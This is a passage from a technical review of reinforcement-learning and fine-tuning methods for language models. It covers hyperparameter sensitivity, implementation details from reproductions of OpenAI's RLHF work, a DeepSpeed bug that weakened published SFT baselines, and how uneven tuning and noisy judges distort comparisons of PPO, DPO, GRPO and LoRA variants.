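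Khatri and colleagues found almost no effect from the same choice. The studies differ in data and group size, and Khatri and colleagues compared curves fitted to much longer runs, so a difference in early stability might not have shown up in the curves' ceilings. They also got the best results by giving each prompt equal weight in the loss, whereas Liu and colleagues favoured equal weight for each token, at least on pretrained models.

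Liu and colleagues then combined the mixed normalisation and the token average with PPO's ordinary clipped loss, without a value model. This simple method beat both GRPO and DAPO on average across six mathematics benchmarks. Fixing the learning rate kept it from confounding their comparisons, but the techniques that failed might have worked at a different rate. Models that had already been post-trained gained only about 2% from further reinforcement learning, which left little room for differences between techniques.

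#### Learning rate, clip range and group size

Smaller studies suggest which ordinary settings need the most care. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, names the learning-rate schedule and the clip range as the most sensitive. It gives a safe learning rate of 0.0000005 to 0.000001 for a 14-billion-parameter model and reports that 0.00001 makes small models collapse. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model was steadier at 0.000001, but a higher rate gave better accuracy despite larger swings.

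A clip range that works for GRPO can fail in GSPO, even though the two algorithms are closely related. The guide recommends about 0.2 below and 0.28 above for GRPO, but only about 0.0003 for GSPO. It warns that using 0.2 in GSPO makes training fail immediately with invalid numbers. GSPO averages the change over the whole response, so its ratio stays far closer to 1 than a single token's ratio does, and a range of 0.2 would hardly ever limit it.

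*In-Context VLA* (2026), which trains a model to control robots, reports quick gains as the group size rose to 16 responses and then a plateau, while compute kept rising roughly in proportion to group size. Accuracy was fairly flat for KL coefficients between 0.005 and 0.02 and fell outside that range. DeepSeekMath, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, used 64 responses per prompt and a coefficient of 0.04. Memory can force a smaller group. By the guide's estimate, one H100 can generate about 239 responses at once with a context of about 1,000 tokens, but only about 7 with 32,000 tokens. A laboratory with fewer GPUs may therefore run a "GRPO baseline" with a much smaller group than the original, and get more prompts from which the policy learns nothing.

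## Implementation details that decide whether a reproduction works

Two teams can use the same equations and settings and still train different models, because training code involves many choices that papers don't mention. Shengyi Huang, then at Hugging Face, was the first author of two open reproductions of OpenAI's early RLHF work, which document these choices in detail.

### OpenAI's 2019 program

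In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Huang, Liu and von Werra rewrote in PyTorch the TensorFlow code that Ziegler and colleagues had used to train GPT-2 to continue text in a given style. The new code's learning curves nearly matched the original's on the two style tasks, sentiment and descriptiveness.

To make that comparison, they first had to get the old program running. Some of OpenAI's data was corrupted or missing, so they substituted similar public datasets. The match therefore shows that the two programs behave alike, but it is weaker evidence that either would reproduce the 2019 results. The old program also needed eight V100 GPUs with 32 GB each. It ran out of memory on the 16 GB version, and its version of TensorFlow didn't work on the newer A100. Only Amazon's cloud rented the right machine, at about $31 an hour.

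"The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO" did not reproduce the summarisation results of Ziegler and colleagues (2019). One run took almost four days, which cost roughly $3,000 at the AWS price of about $31 an hour. The reward went up, but the policy overfitted and didn't learn the "smart copier" behaviour that Ziegler and colleagues had described, in which the model copies whole sentences from the input but skips irrelevant preamble.

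"The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO" had to match some details that were in OpenAI's code but not in the paper. For example, OpenAI's program gives each of its eight processes a different random seed for sampling but shuffles the data with the same seed in all of them. The reproduction describes this as a probable bug, but anyone who wants identical curves has to copy it.

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper gives the distribution of the starting weights in the reward model's output layer as N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the width of the model. The code uses 1/√(d + 1), and both reproductions call the paper's version a typo. The difference may only be one of notation, because the second parameter of a normal distribution is usually the variance in mathematics and the standard deviation in programming libraries. A programmer who took the printed value as a standard deviation would start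 a model of width 2,048 with output-layer weights about 45 times too small.

#### One optimiser, two formulas

The largest surprise came from Adam, the optimiser both programs used. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its squared gradient. It adds a small constant ε to the square root of the second average, to prevent division by almost zero, and divides the first average by the result. Both averages start at zero, so Adam scales them up in early steps to correct for this. PyTorch adds ε after this correction and TensorFlow adds it before.

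When Adam's ε is set to the same value in PyTorch and TensorFlow, it is in effect larger in TensorFlow by a factor of 1/√(1 − β₂ᵗ) at step t, where β₂ sets how slowly the average of squared gradients changes. At the usual β₂ of 0.999, this factor is 32 at the first step, 3.2 at step 100 and 1.3 at step 1,000. If ε and a parameter's first gradient are both 0.00001, PyTorch moves the parameter by 50% of the learning rate and TensorFlow moves it by 3%. With the same ε and a first gradient of 0.001, PyTorch moves it by 99% and TensorFlow by 76%. PyTorch therefore makes larger early updates, especially to parameters with small gradients.

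To measure the effect, Huang, Liu and von Werra recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's program and trained on them with each version. These are the measurements after two epochs:

| Measure | OpenAI's program (TensorFlow) | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of tokens clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
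| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The last column nearly matches the original, so the position of ε accounts for most of the gap. In full training runs, the two versions performed about equally well on the smallest GPT-2. On GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused spikes in the KL divergence, which reached 17.5 with one seed although the target was 6.

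The 2024 reproduction used PyTorch's Adam formula with an ε of 0.00001, and its larger models trained well, so the formula isn't faulty. But a learning rate tuned in one framework can be too high in the other for the first few hundred steps, and readers can't tell from "Adam, ε = 0.00001" which version a paper used.

### Summarising Reddit posts

In 2024, Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts. They chose it because summaries are short and bad ones are easy to recognise, which makes testing a pipeline quicker. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters through all three stages, using four seeds for each size, and released all 36 models with their training logs.

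They reproduced the trend in OpenAI's paper that larger models did better at each stage. Because they used different starting models and a different judge, their best policy's win rate of nearly 80% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's results. Their paper lists 25 implementation details, and for several of them it is clear what goes wrong if they are implemented incorrectly.

#### Learning when to stop

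The texts in a batch have different lengths, so the program fills the shorter ones with a padding token. GPT-style models often come without one, and programmers commonly reuse the end-of-text token. When the SFT program then leaves padding out of the loss, it also leaves out the real end-of-text token at the end of each demonstration. The model therefore isn't trained to end its answers, and it often keeps writing until the length limit. A separate padding token solves the problem.

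The damage would carry over into PPO, because a reward model's score is meaningful only at the end-of-text token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that if responses are regularly cut off, the reward model receives unfamiliar input and gives unpredictable scores. The usual remedy is to give unfinished responses a fixed low score. OpenAI's 2019 program gave −1 to any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24. Huang and colleagues suspect that the 2020 program did the same for summaries without an end-of-text token, and they adopted that rule.

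The −1 given to unfinished summaries can be higher than the score of a finished one. Huang and colleagues shift their reward model's scores so that human-written summaries average zero. In two of their printed examples, the SFT model's finished summaries score −3.4 and −4.0, so leaving them unfinished would have raised their scores. This apparently did no harm, because the SFT model had already learned to stop and good finished summaries score well above −1. With a weaker SFT model or a wider range of scores, the same constant could reward rambling. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models, uses −10. *VinePPO* (2024) has no special score and applies the ordinary reward to the last token of the cut-off response. This is safer with a checker that looks for a correct answer than with a reward model that must score an incomplete response.

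#### Keeping the probabilities consistent

Dropout switches off a random part of the network on each pass to prevent overfitting, so the same weights give a token different probabilities on successive passes. PPO's ratio then differs from 1 before any update, so clipping can block updates for tokens whose probability hasn't really changed, and the KL penalty includes noise unrelated to drift. Both reproductions turn dropout off, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019.

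The sampling temperature can cause a similar inconsistency. The program divides the network's raw outputs by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two tokens have raw outputs of 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.81 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.73 at a temperature of 1. A program that samples at 0.7 has to apply the same division when it computes probabilities for training. When Huang, Liu and von Werra left out this division in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

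#### Cutting and padding the text

OpenAI's summarisation program limits each prompt to 512 tokens. If a prompt is longer, the program removes the post's last paragraph. Cutting the prompt at token 512 would remove the final "TL;DR:" that cues the summary, and would often break a sentence. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, removing the paragraph shortens a prompt from 519 tokens to 449.

How much text fits within a token limit also depends on the model's tokenizer. OpenAI's human-written summaries had at most 48 tokens, but the same summaries have up to 53 with Pythia's tokenizer. Keeping the limit at 48 would have cut some good summaries short, and they would have scored −1 under the rule above.

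Padding goes on the left of the prompt during generation, so the program has to number positions from the first real token. Hugging Face's library does this automatically during generation. According to a comment in the 2023 reproduction's code, generation collapsed when the programmers also passed in their own position numbers.

Other differences are harmless. Moving the padding from right to left changed the average score of the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model by only 0.0005. TensorFlow and PyTorch compute variance slightly differently by default. For nine rewards, TensorFlow gave 0.067 and PyTorch gave 0.075, but the difference is negligible over the roughly 27,000 tokens in one of Huang and colleagues' PPO batches.

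#### Where the value model starts

OpenAI changed how it initializes the value model between its 2019 and 2020 work. In the 2019 program, the value model's output layer starts with weights of zero, so it predicts zero for every token. In the 2020 work, the value model starts as a copy of the reward model. Huang and colleagues follow the later practice and cite earlier research reporting that it improves the first updates and reduces drift. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) and *Tulu 3* also initialize the value model from the reward model.

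This worked for short summaries, but when Yuan and colleagues used the same starting point for long mathematics answers, their runs collapsed, so whether it works can depend on the task.

#### Whitening

Whitening a batch of numbers means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. OpenAI's code whitens the advantages before each update so that their scale stays constant. It also whitens the rewards, but then adds the mean back.

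In Huang and colleagues' comparison, reward whitening made summaries shorter and lowered the win rate, though not among summaries of similar length. The formula suggests a possible reason for the shorter summaries, though the experiment didn't isolate it. If each summary has 30 tokens and a score of 4.5, and the KL penalties are close to zero, the rewards are about zero for 29 tokens and 4.5 for the last one, with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.81. After whitening, the last token's reward is about 5.5 and each of the others has a reward of −0.04, so every extra token slightly lowers the total. If the scores were above about 5.6, the standard deviation would exceed 1 and each extra token would slightly raise the total. Whitening could therefore shorten or lengthen responses, depending on how high the reward model's scores are.

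### Tested details and copied ones

The two reproductions tested only a few of the details in these lists and kept most of the others because OpenAI's code had them, so some of the details may not be necessary.

| Detail | Evidence in the two reproductions |
|---|---|
| Reward whitening | Runs with and without it |
| Adam's formula | Same recorded data, then full runs at two model sizes |
| Dividing by the sampling temperature | One informal test |
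| Separate padding token | Follows from how the loss works, no ablation |
| No dropout | Follows from PPO's ratio, no ablation |
| Score of −1 for unfinished responses | Copied from 2019, a guess for 2020 |
| Value model copied from the reward model | Copied, with support from earlier research |
| Removing the last paragraph | Copied |
| Advantage whitening | Copied |

A model can't learn to produce a token that never enters the loss, so the padding rule doesn't need an experiment to support it. Advantage whitening and the exact starting weights do need testing. They may matter a great deal or not at all, and matching OpenAI's curves can't show which, because a reproduction that copies every detail also copies any that have no effect. Reward whitening, the one optional step that Huang and colleagues did test, lowered the win rate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that popular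 open-source tools vary widely in such details, so many "PPO baselines" differ in ways that no settings table shows.

### One learning rate on one task

Huang and colleagues used a single learning rate of 0.000003 instead of running separate sweeps as OpenAI did, which makes their recipe easy to repeat. Their success with one rate doesn't show that the pipeline is insensitive to the learning rate.

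Huang and colleagues' learning rate worked for three model sizes and three kinds of training, and 10 of the 12 PPO runs avoided severe over-optimisation. A very fragile recipe would probably have failed more often. But there were no runs at 0.000001 or 0.00001, so the results don't show whether the recipe is robust to nearby rates. In O'Neill and colleagues' sweep of SFT settings, a rate only three times the best one made many runs fail. Huang and colleagues' rate is also the highest of the five PPO policy rates compared earlier, up to 15 times the others. The short summaries may also have made the task more forgiving.

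A side experiment shows the risk of using one learning rate for different methods. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models with the same comparisons, data order and learning rate as their reward models, and a β of 0.05. At every size and with every seed, DPO ranked the validation pairs less accurately than the reward model did. They suggest several causes, such as DPO having to change the probabilities of many tokens where a reward model can adjust its output layer. But DPO may also have needed another learning rate or a lower β. Mahadik and colleagues' results for DPO make that quite plausible, and without a sweep, the experiment can't separate the effect of these settings from the other causes.

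### A library bug that weakened published baselines

In both reproductions, researchers read the code line by line. Most researchers rely on a training library, and a mistake in the library can affect many papers.

Several papers had reported better results on mathematics from mixed-policy methods, which combine learning from demonstrations and reinforcement learning in a single stage, than from the standard sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that many of these papers used the same SFT setup, in which two bugs lowered the baseline's scores.

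The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training models across many GPUs. When a batch doesn't fit in memory, the program splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then makes one update. To save GPU memory, it can also keep the optimiser's data in the computer's ordinary memory (CPU offloading). With this option on, DeepSpeed passed only the first micro-batch's gradient to the optimiser. If a GPU processed its share of the batch in four micro-batches, the model learned nothing from three of them. DeepSpeed gave no error message, and the loss still fell.

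The other bug was in how OpenRLHF, a library built on DeepSpeed, averaged the SFT loss. The loss should be the mean over all response tokens, but OpenRLHF took the mean within each group of examples and then averaged those means. Suppose one group has 100 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0 and another has 900 tokens with a mean loss of 0.5. The correct average is 0.55, but OpenRLHF gets 0.75 because each token in the small group counts nine times as much as a token in the large one.

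Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times in each condition. They also ran SFT in verl, a library that doesn't use DeepSpeed.

| SFT program | Average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The optimiser bug lowered scores by about five points. The averaging bug lowered them by 0.6 to 0.8 points, which is similar to or larger than the variation between runs. The repaired program's results agree with verl's, which is strong evidence that the repairs are right.

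The DeepSpeed bug biased the comparisons because it affected the SFT baseline but not the mixed-policy methods. Researchers trained the mixed-policy methods in verl, but in at least some of the papers they trained the SFT baseline in a library that used DeepSpeed. On six mathematics benchmarks, a slightly different set from the one in the table, corrected SFT alone averaged 52.2, compared with the 50.1 reported for LUFFY, the method whose SFT setup many of the others had copied. Corrected SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0, compared with 53.2 for the best published mixed-policy result.

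Part of that 3.8-point lead may come from extra training. By Limozin and colleagues' count, the full sequence took about twice as much computation as LUFFY. But a shorter version, with 50 reinforcement learning steps instead of 500, scored 55.6 using about half of LUFFY's computation.

At least one weak baseline came from its training settings rather than a bug. SRFT, the method that scored 53.2, had been compared with an SFT model trained at a tenth of the learning rate used by the others, with twice the batch size and a different schedule. Limozin and colleagues' SFT model averaged 48.3 under those settings and 53.8 under the usual ones, a 5.5-point drop as large as the one the bugs caused. SRFT still kept a lead on three science and general-knowledge tests, at 62.5 to 59.9.

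The evidence is less complete for some of the other methods. One paper's SFT configuration is unreleased and another paper doesn't describe its settings, so Limozin and colleagues assume that both had the same problem. No one tested a mixed-policy stage on top of a properly trained SFT model, which might still help. The results overturn the published comparisons, but they don't show that the methods are useless.

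#### How long such a bug can last

The DeepSpeed bug came from a September 2024 change, *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, which corrected a different error in how the library added up gradients. Researchers trained with the bug for about a year and a half, until *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm* removed it in 2026. According to that later change, someone had already pointed out the bug in a comment on the earlier one.

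A later DeepSpeed fix, *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1*, corrects a bug that left the last micro-batch's gradient out of the average across GPUs under another combination of settings. With eight GPUs and four micro-batches, the error is about 22% of the gradient at each step, according to the formula given with the fix. Such fixes are common enough that *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) could analyse 313 bug-fixing changes from only two language-model libraries.

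Whether a bug affects a paper depends on the software versions and settings it used. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on training models in several languages, checks its setup against both bugs that Limozin and colleagues found. It rules out the optimiser bug because the optimiser's data stayed on the GPU, and the averaging bug because its library versions came after the fix. Readers can verify this only because the paper reports its library versions and offloading settings.

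Without such records, even the people who ran an experiment may be unable to explain a change. *What Broke & Why* describes a model that generated text using a small add-on network, which proposes tokens for the main model to accept or reject. The acceptance measure was about 0.283 in one run and about 0.0005 in another, which used the same model and add-on but a later version of the inference engine SGLang, and again there was no error message. The new version may be the cause, but this is uncertain because the original launch options were not fully recoverable.

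## Comparing methods when each is tuned

Even when the code is correct, a fair comparison requires tuning every method. The result then depends on how thoroughly the researchers tuned each method, how they picked the best run and how noisy the final measurement was.

### A measure of sensitivity

The definition of sensitivity in the first section depends on what counts as a reasonable default, and people can disagree about that. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by comparing two kinds of tuning. They define an algorithm's sensitivity as its mean score when each task gets its own best setting, minus the mean score of the one setting that does best across all tasks. With S(e, h) for the score on task e with setting h, and N tasks,

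sensitivity = (1/N) × Σₑ maxₕ S(e, h) − maxₕ [(1/N) × Σₑ S(e, h)].

Suppose an algorithm has two possible settings and researchers test it on two tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Setting B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Best setting for each task | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |

The sensitivity is 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15. Another algorithm might score 0.70 on both tasks at every setting, so its sensitivity is zero. It scores lower than the first algorithm if researchers tune for each task (0.70 against 0.80) but higher if they must keep one setting (0.70 against 0.65). Which result matters more depends on whether users will tune again for every new task. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, assume that they won't. Their benchmark allows each algorithm a single setting for all tasks,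 to encourage algorithms that need little tuning.

Scores from different tasks need a common scale before anyone can average them. Adkins and colleagues trained simulated robots, and good settings earned far more reward on the half-cheetah running task than on the swimmer task. They therefore rescaled each score by subtracting the 5th percentile of all results on that task and dividing by the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles.

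Their experiment covered plain PPO and six variants that normalise some quantity during training. They tried five values for each of four hyperparameters: the policy's learning rate, the value model's learning rate, λ, and the weight of an entropy bonus. This gave 625 combinations per version. They ran each combination 200 times on each of five tasks, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs.

All three ways of normalising advantages raised PPO's score with per-task tuning, but they also raised its sensitivity. Researchers often normalise because they expect it to make PPO easier to tune, and these results contradict that for advantages. None of the six variants improved both score and sensitivity.

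The size of each change matters too, because the score with one fixed setting is the tuned score minus the sensitivity. Whitening the advantages, as OpenAI's RLHF code does, raised the tuned score by more than it raised sensitivity, so it helped both with per-task tuning and with one fixed setting. The other two variants, which scale advantages by the range of recent returns, raised sensitivity by more than they raised the tuned score. They beat plain PPO when tuned for each task but did worse with one fixed setting.

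Two equally sensitive algorithms can need different amounts of tuning, since one may depend on a single hyperparameter and the other on several. Adkins and colleagues therefore also counted how many hyperparameters need per-task tuning to reach 95% of the best score. Plain PPO and one of the advantage variants swapped ranks as more hyperparameters were tuned per task.

The measure can only be interpreted relative to the tasks and the grid of settings used to compute it. Adkins and colleagues warn that adding easy tasks, on which every setting does well, would make an algorithm look less sensitive. Noise makes it look more sensitive. Each term takes a maximum over noisy scores, and lucky results raise the per-task maxima more than they raise the maximum of an average. A sweep with one seed would therefore overstate sensitivity, which gives Adkins and colleagues a good reason to use 200 runs.

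Experiments on small networks that control simulated robots can't show how sensitive PPO is to its settings when it trains a language model. Measuring that would require running the same grid of settings on several combinations of model and dataset. Mahadik and colleagues came close to this design in their DPO sweeps, and found cases where the best setting on one dataset was the worst on another.

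### The dispute over PPO

Reinforcement learning researchers warned about unfair comparisons before RLHF became common. In 2017, Peter Henderson and colleagues showed that published results could change with the random seed, the hyperparameters and the codebase. In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced much of PPO's advantage over an earlier algorithm to details of its code rather than to its clipped objective. Papers on RLHF still reached opposite conclusions about PPO in 2024, and differences in tuning explain part of the disagreement.

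#### REINFORCE against PPO

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that PPO is needlessly complicated for RLHF. PPO was designed for policies that start from random weights, where a single bad update can do great damage. An SFT model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates should be less erratic.

They trained Pythia 6.9B to summarise Reddit posts, and both Pythia and Llama 7B to respond in dialogues. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones, and their dialogue responses with the preferred responses in the data. The table gives win rates in percent.

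| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. The vanilla policy gradient in the third row is PPO with λ set to 1 and without the clipped ratio. In a separate test, removing the clipping at λ = 1 hardly changed the reward, while lowering λ steadily reduced it. The 20-point gap between PPO and the vanilla version on Llama therefore probably comes mostly from PPO's λ setting. REINFORCE, which treats the whole response as one action, beat the vanilla version by only 0.3 to 3 points. Most of RLOO's remaining lead came from drawing several responses to each prompt, which requires more sampling.

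The tuning was light and uneven. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and two for PPO, and they describe no search for DPO. All methods ended up with a learning rate of 0.000001, the lowest in the search, so PPO's best rate may have been lower. PPO's dialogue responses on Llama also averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO and 104 for DPO, which suggests that the PPO policy had settled into giving minimal answers.

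The PPO baseline also looks weak next to the win rate of nearly 80% that Huang and colleagues reached with the same Pythia model on nearly the same task. They used GPT-3.5 as the judge, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but PPO could probably score higher than the 67.6% in the table.

#### PPO against DPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected instead that PPO did badly in academic comparisons because researchers ran it badly. They added three techniques to a standard PPO program, one after another. The table shows the reward on a dialogue task, scored by a reward model not used in training, and the percentage of APPS programming problems solved within five attempts.

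| Version | Dialogue | Introductory problems | Interview problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| PPO with a batch size of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Advantage normalisation added | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| Larger batches added | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| Slowly moving reference model added | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

The plain version of PPO was close to the best one on dialogue, but on programming it made the model much worse than SFT, while the full version was clearly better. A researcher who checked a PPO setup only on dialogue could easily publish a broken PPO baseline for code.

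Xu and colleagues then found that PPO beat DPO on every dialogue and programming task. On CodeContest, a set of harder competition problems, the PPO model solved 22.4%, the SFT model 15.2% and the DPO model none. The DPO model's outputs on this set included many meaningless code fragments.

DPO started at 15.2% and ended at zero, which looks more like a failed run than its best performance. The team fixed DPO's learning rate at 0.000001 and its β at 0.1, and tuned only its batch size. In a side experiment, β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 gave nearly equal results on dialogue and on APPS, but the team did not try 0.01, which worked best in many of the later sweeps by Mahadik and colleagues. The team also kept the PPO checkpoint with the best validation score, but trained DPO for a set number of epochs.

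The dialogue evidence is weaker than the programming evidence. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated PPO's response better 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. Human raters gave similar results, favoring PPO's response 45% of the time and DPO's 29%.

Xu and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on tuning. Suppose the data contain one comparison, in which response 1 beats response 2, and the reference model never writes response 3. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when response 2 has a probability of zero, even if the policy writes response 3 nine times out of ten. PPO can't converge to that policy, because the KL penalty for writing a response the reference model never writes is infinite.

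Real DPO runs stop long before the loss reaches its minimum, so the example shows a risk rather than a typical result. Experiments with different starting models suggest that the risk also exists in practice. On APPS, DPO solved 0.24% of problems when it started from a pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from an SFT model closer to the preference data. PPO's rate rose from 13.8% to 15.1%. Repeating DPO with new comparisons of the policy's own responses made dialogue safer but still left the programming models below SFT on average. Better tuning might narrow the gap with PPO, but it can't add comparisons missing from the data.

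*Unpacking DPO and PPO* found a much smaller difference. One of its authors summarises the results for Llama 2 13B in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*. DPO added 1.3 points with an older set of comparisons and 2.9 with the UltraFeedback data. Replacing DPO with PPO on the same data added another 1.2 points. A much larger reward model and more reasoning prompts did not reliably improve the results further. The comparison data therefore mattered more than the algorithm.

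The summary gives no settings for either method. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) describes the hyperparameter search in this line of work as limited. Interconnects also reports that the same team had less success when it moved PPO from Llama 2 to other base models, as would be expected if PPO's settings transferred poorly.

Papers for and against PPO agree on the value of λ. The successful PPO of Xu and colleagues used a λ of 1, the value that Ahmadian and colleagues found best, along with batches of 512 and normalised advantages. It is closer to the vanilla policy gradient in *Back to Basics* than its name suggests. These papers show that PPO can lose to other methods when it is poorly configured, but they can't establish which algorithm is best after tuning, because none of them thoroughly searched the settings of both PPO and its alternatives.

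### Seventeen algorithms on one grid

Spangher and colleagues tried to settle such questions by giving every algorithm a hyperparameter search of the same size. They tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, on Reddit summaries with two kinds of reward and on dialogue with one. For each algorithm, they tried 27 combinations of three learning rates, three KL weights and three values of a setting specific to that algorithm.

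The base model was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with a separate version for each task. The team chose the best run for each algorithm, then had a 7-billion-parameter Gemma compare that run's responses with the SFT model's on 200 prompts. These are some of the win rates in percent.

| Algorithm | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
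| IPO, a relative of DPO | 69 | 51 |
| Imitating the best of several samples (best-of-N) | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

Spangher and colleagues found consistently strong results for GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE. They also describe IPO and best-of-N as consistently strong, but their results don't support this. On dialogue, IPO barely beat the SFT model and best-of-N did slightly worse than PPO. The study's version of DPO used new comparisons collected during training, so its result doesn't apply directly to ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset.

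An equal grid is an advance on the earlier papers, but this one probably missed many of the best settings. Its learning rates were 0.0000001, 0.000001 and 0.00001. The paper lists the best settings it found for 16 algorithms on each of the three tasks, and the lowest learning rate was best in 33 of those 48 cases. An even lower rate might have worked better, and leaving it out may have hurt some algorithms more than others.

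Another nine of the listed settings have a learning rate of 0.0000005, which isn't in the stated grid. The grid accounts for about 1,400 runs, fewer than half of the total, so the team evidently ran many others. The paper doesn't report which algorithms got the extra runs, so readers can't check that the budgets were equal.

PPO was also tuned less thoroughly than REINFORCE, although each method got 27 runs. The third setting tuned for PPO was the sampling temperature, which left λ, the clip range, the value model's learning rate and the number of passes over each batch untuned. REINFORCE doesn't have most of these settings, so its 27 runs covered a larger share of the settings that could hurt its results. Given how much λ mattered in *Back to Basics*, PPO's low ranking may reflect the choice of its third setting.

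The team chose the best runs by combining the reward with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. Selecting partly by the training reward can favour policies that exploit the reward model. Some policies had learned to do this, and one printed output repeats a single word fragment. The results come from one small model family, and the team reports no repeats with different seeds.

### The effect of a noisy judge

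Spangher and colleagues put the accuracy of their judge at 70%. Suppose its errors are symmetric, meaning that it picks the wrong response 30% of the time whichever model wrote the better one. If the new model's true win rate is w, the judge reports on average

0.7 × w + 0.3 × (1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.4 × w.

A true win rate of 60% then appears as 54%. With 200 prompts, the standard error is the square root of 0.54 × 0.46 / 200, or 3.5 percentage points. The measured win rate is only 4 points above 50%, barely more than one standard error, so a single test could easily show no lead.

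The team chose 200 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. That is about right if the true win rate is 60% and the judge is perfect, since the standard formula then gives 196 prompts. A judge with 70% accuracy would reduce the measured lead over 50% from 10 points to 4. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of that lead, so it would rise to about 1,225.

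The same noise affects the ranking. If two algorithms both have measured win rates near 60%, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so REINFORCE's 6-point lead over PPO on summaries could well be chance. GRPO's 17-point lead is too large for this noise to explain, although variation between training runs adds further noise.

Symmetric errors make good methods look closer together but don't change their order on average. They also limit the measured win rate to 70%, since even a model that always writes the better response would lose 30% of the judgements. GRPO's 75% is above that limit, and DPO's 69% would imply a true win rate of 97.5%, which is hard to believe. The judge was probably more accurate when one response was much better, or it favoured some feature that many of the trained policies shared.

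Judge errors are more dangerous when they favour one method. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the new model wrote the better response but only 50% of the time when the SFT model did. If the models are equally good, the judge is right 70% of the time overall but also gives the new model a 70% win rate. A preference for longer answers could have this effect. Adding prompts would make the win rate more precise but no more accurate, so researchers need to compare the judge with human choices separately for each method.

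### LoRA variants with their own learning rates

The clearest evidence that tuning can erase a method's published advantage comes from SFT. Since LoRA became the usual way to fine-tune with little memory, researchers have proposed many variants and reported large gains over the original. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, examined 64 papers on these variants. Only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together, and 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate.

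Lee and colleagues then trained plain LoRA and nine variants themselves. They tested four learning rates in each of about three orders of magnitude, a range chosen to include every method's best rate. The table shows some of their results for Gemma 3 1B on mathematics problems, with a batch size of 64. Each figure is the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs. PiSSA and MiLoRA start LoRA's added matrices from parts of the original weights, and DoRA trains the size and direction of each change separately.

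| Learning rate | LoRA | DoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000063 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 15.5 | 18.1 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 17.7 | 19.6 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 20.8 | 19.6 | 19.1 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 17.9 | 15.5 |
| Best of all rates tried | 20.5 | 20.8 | 20.0 | 20.7 |

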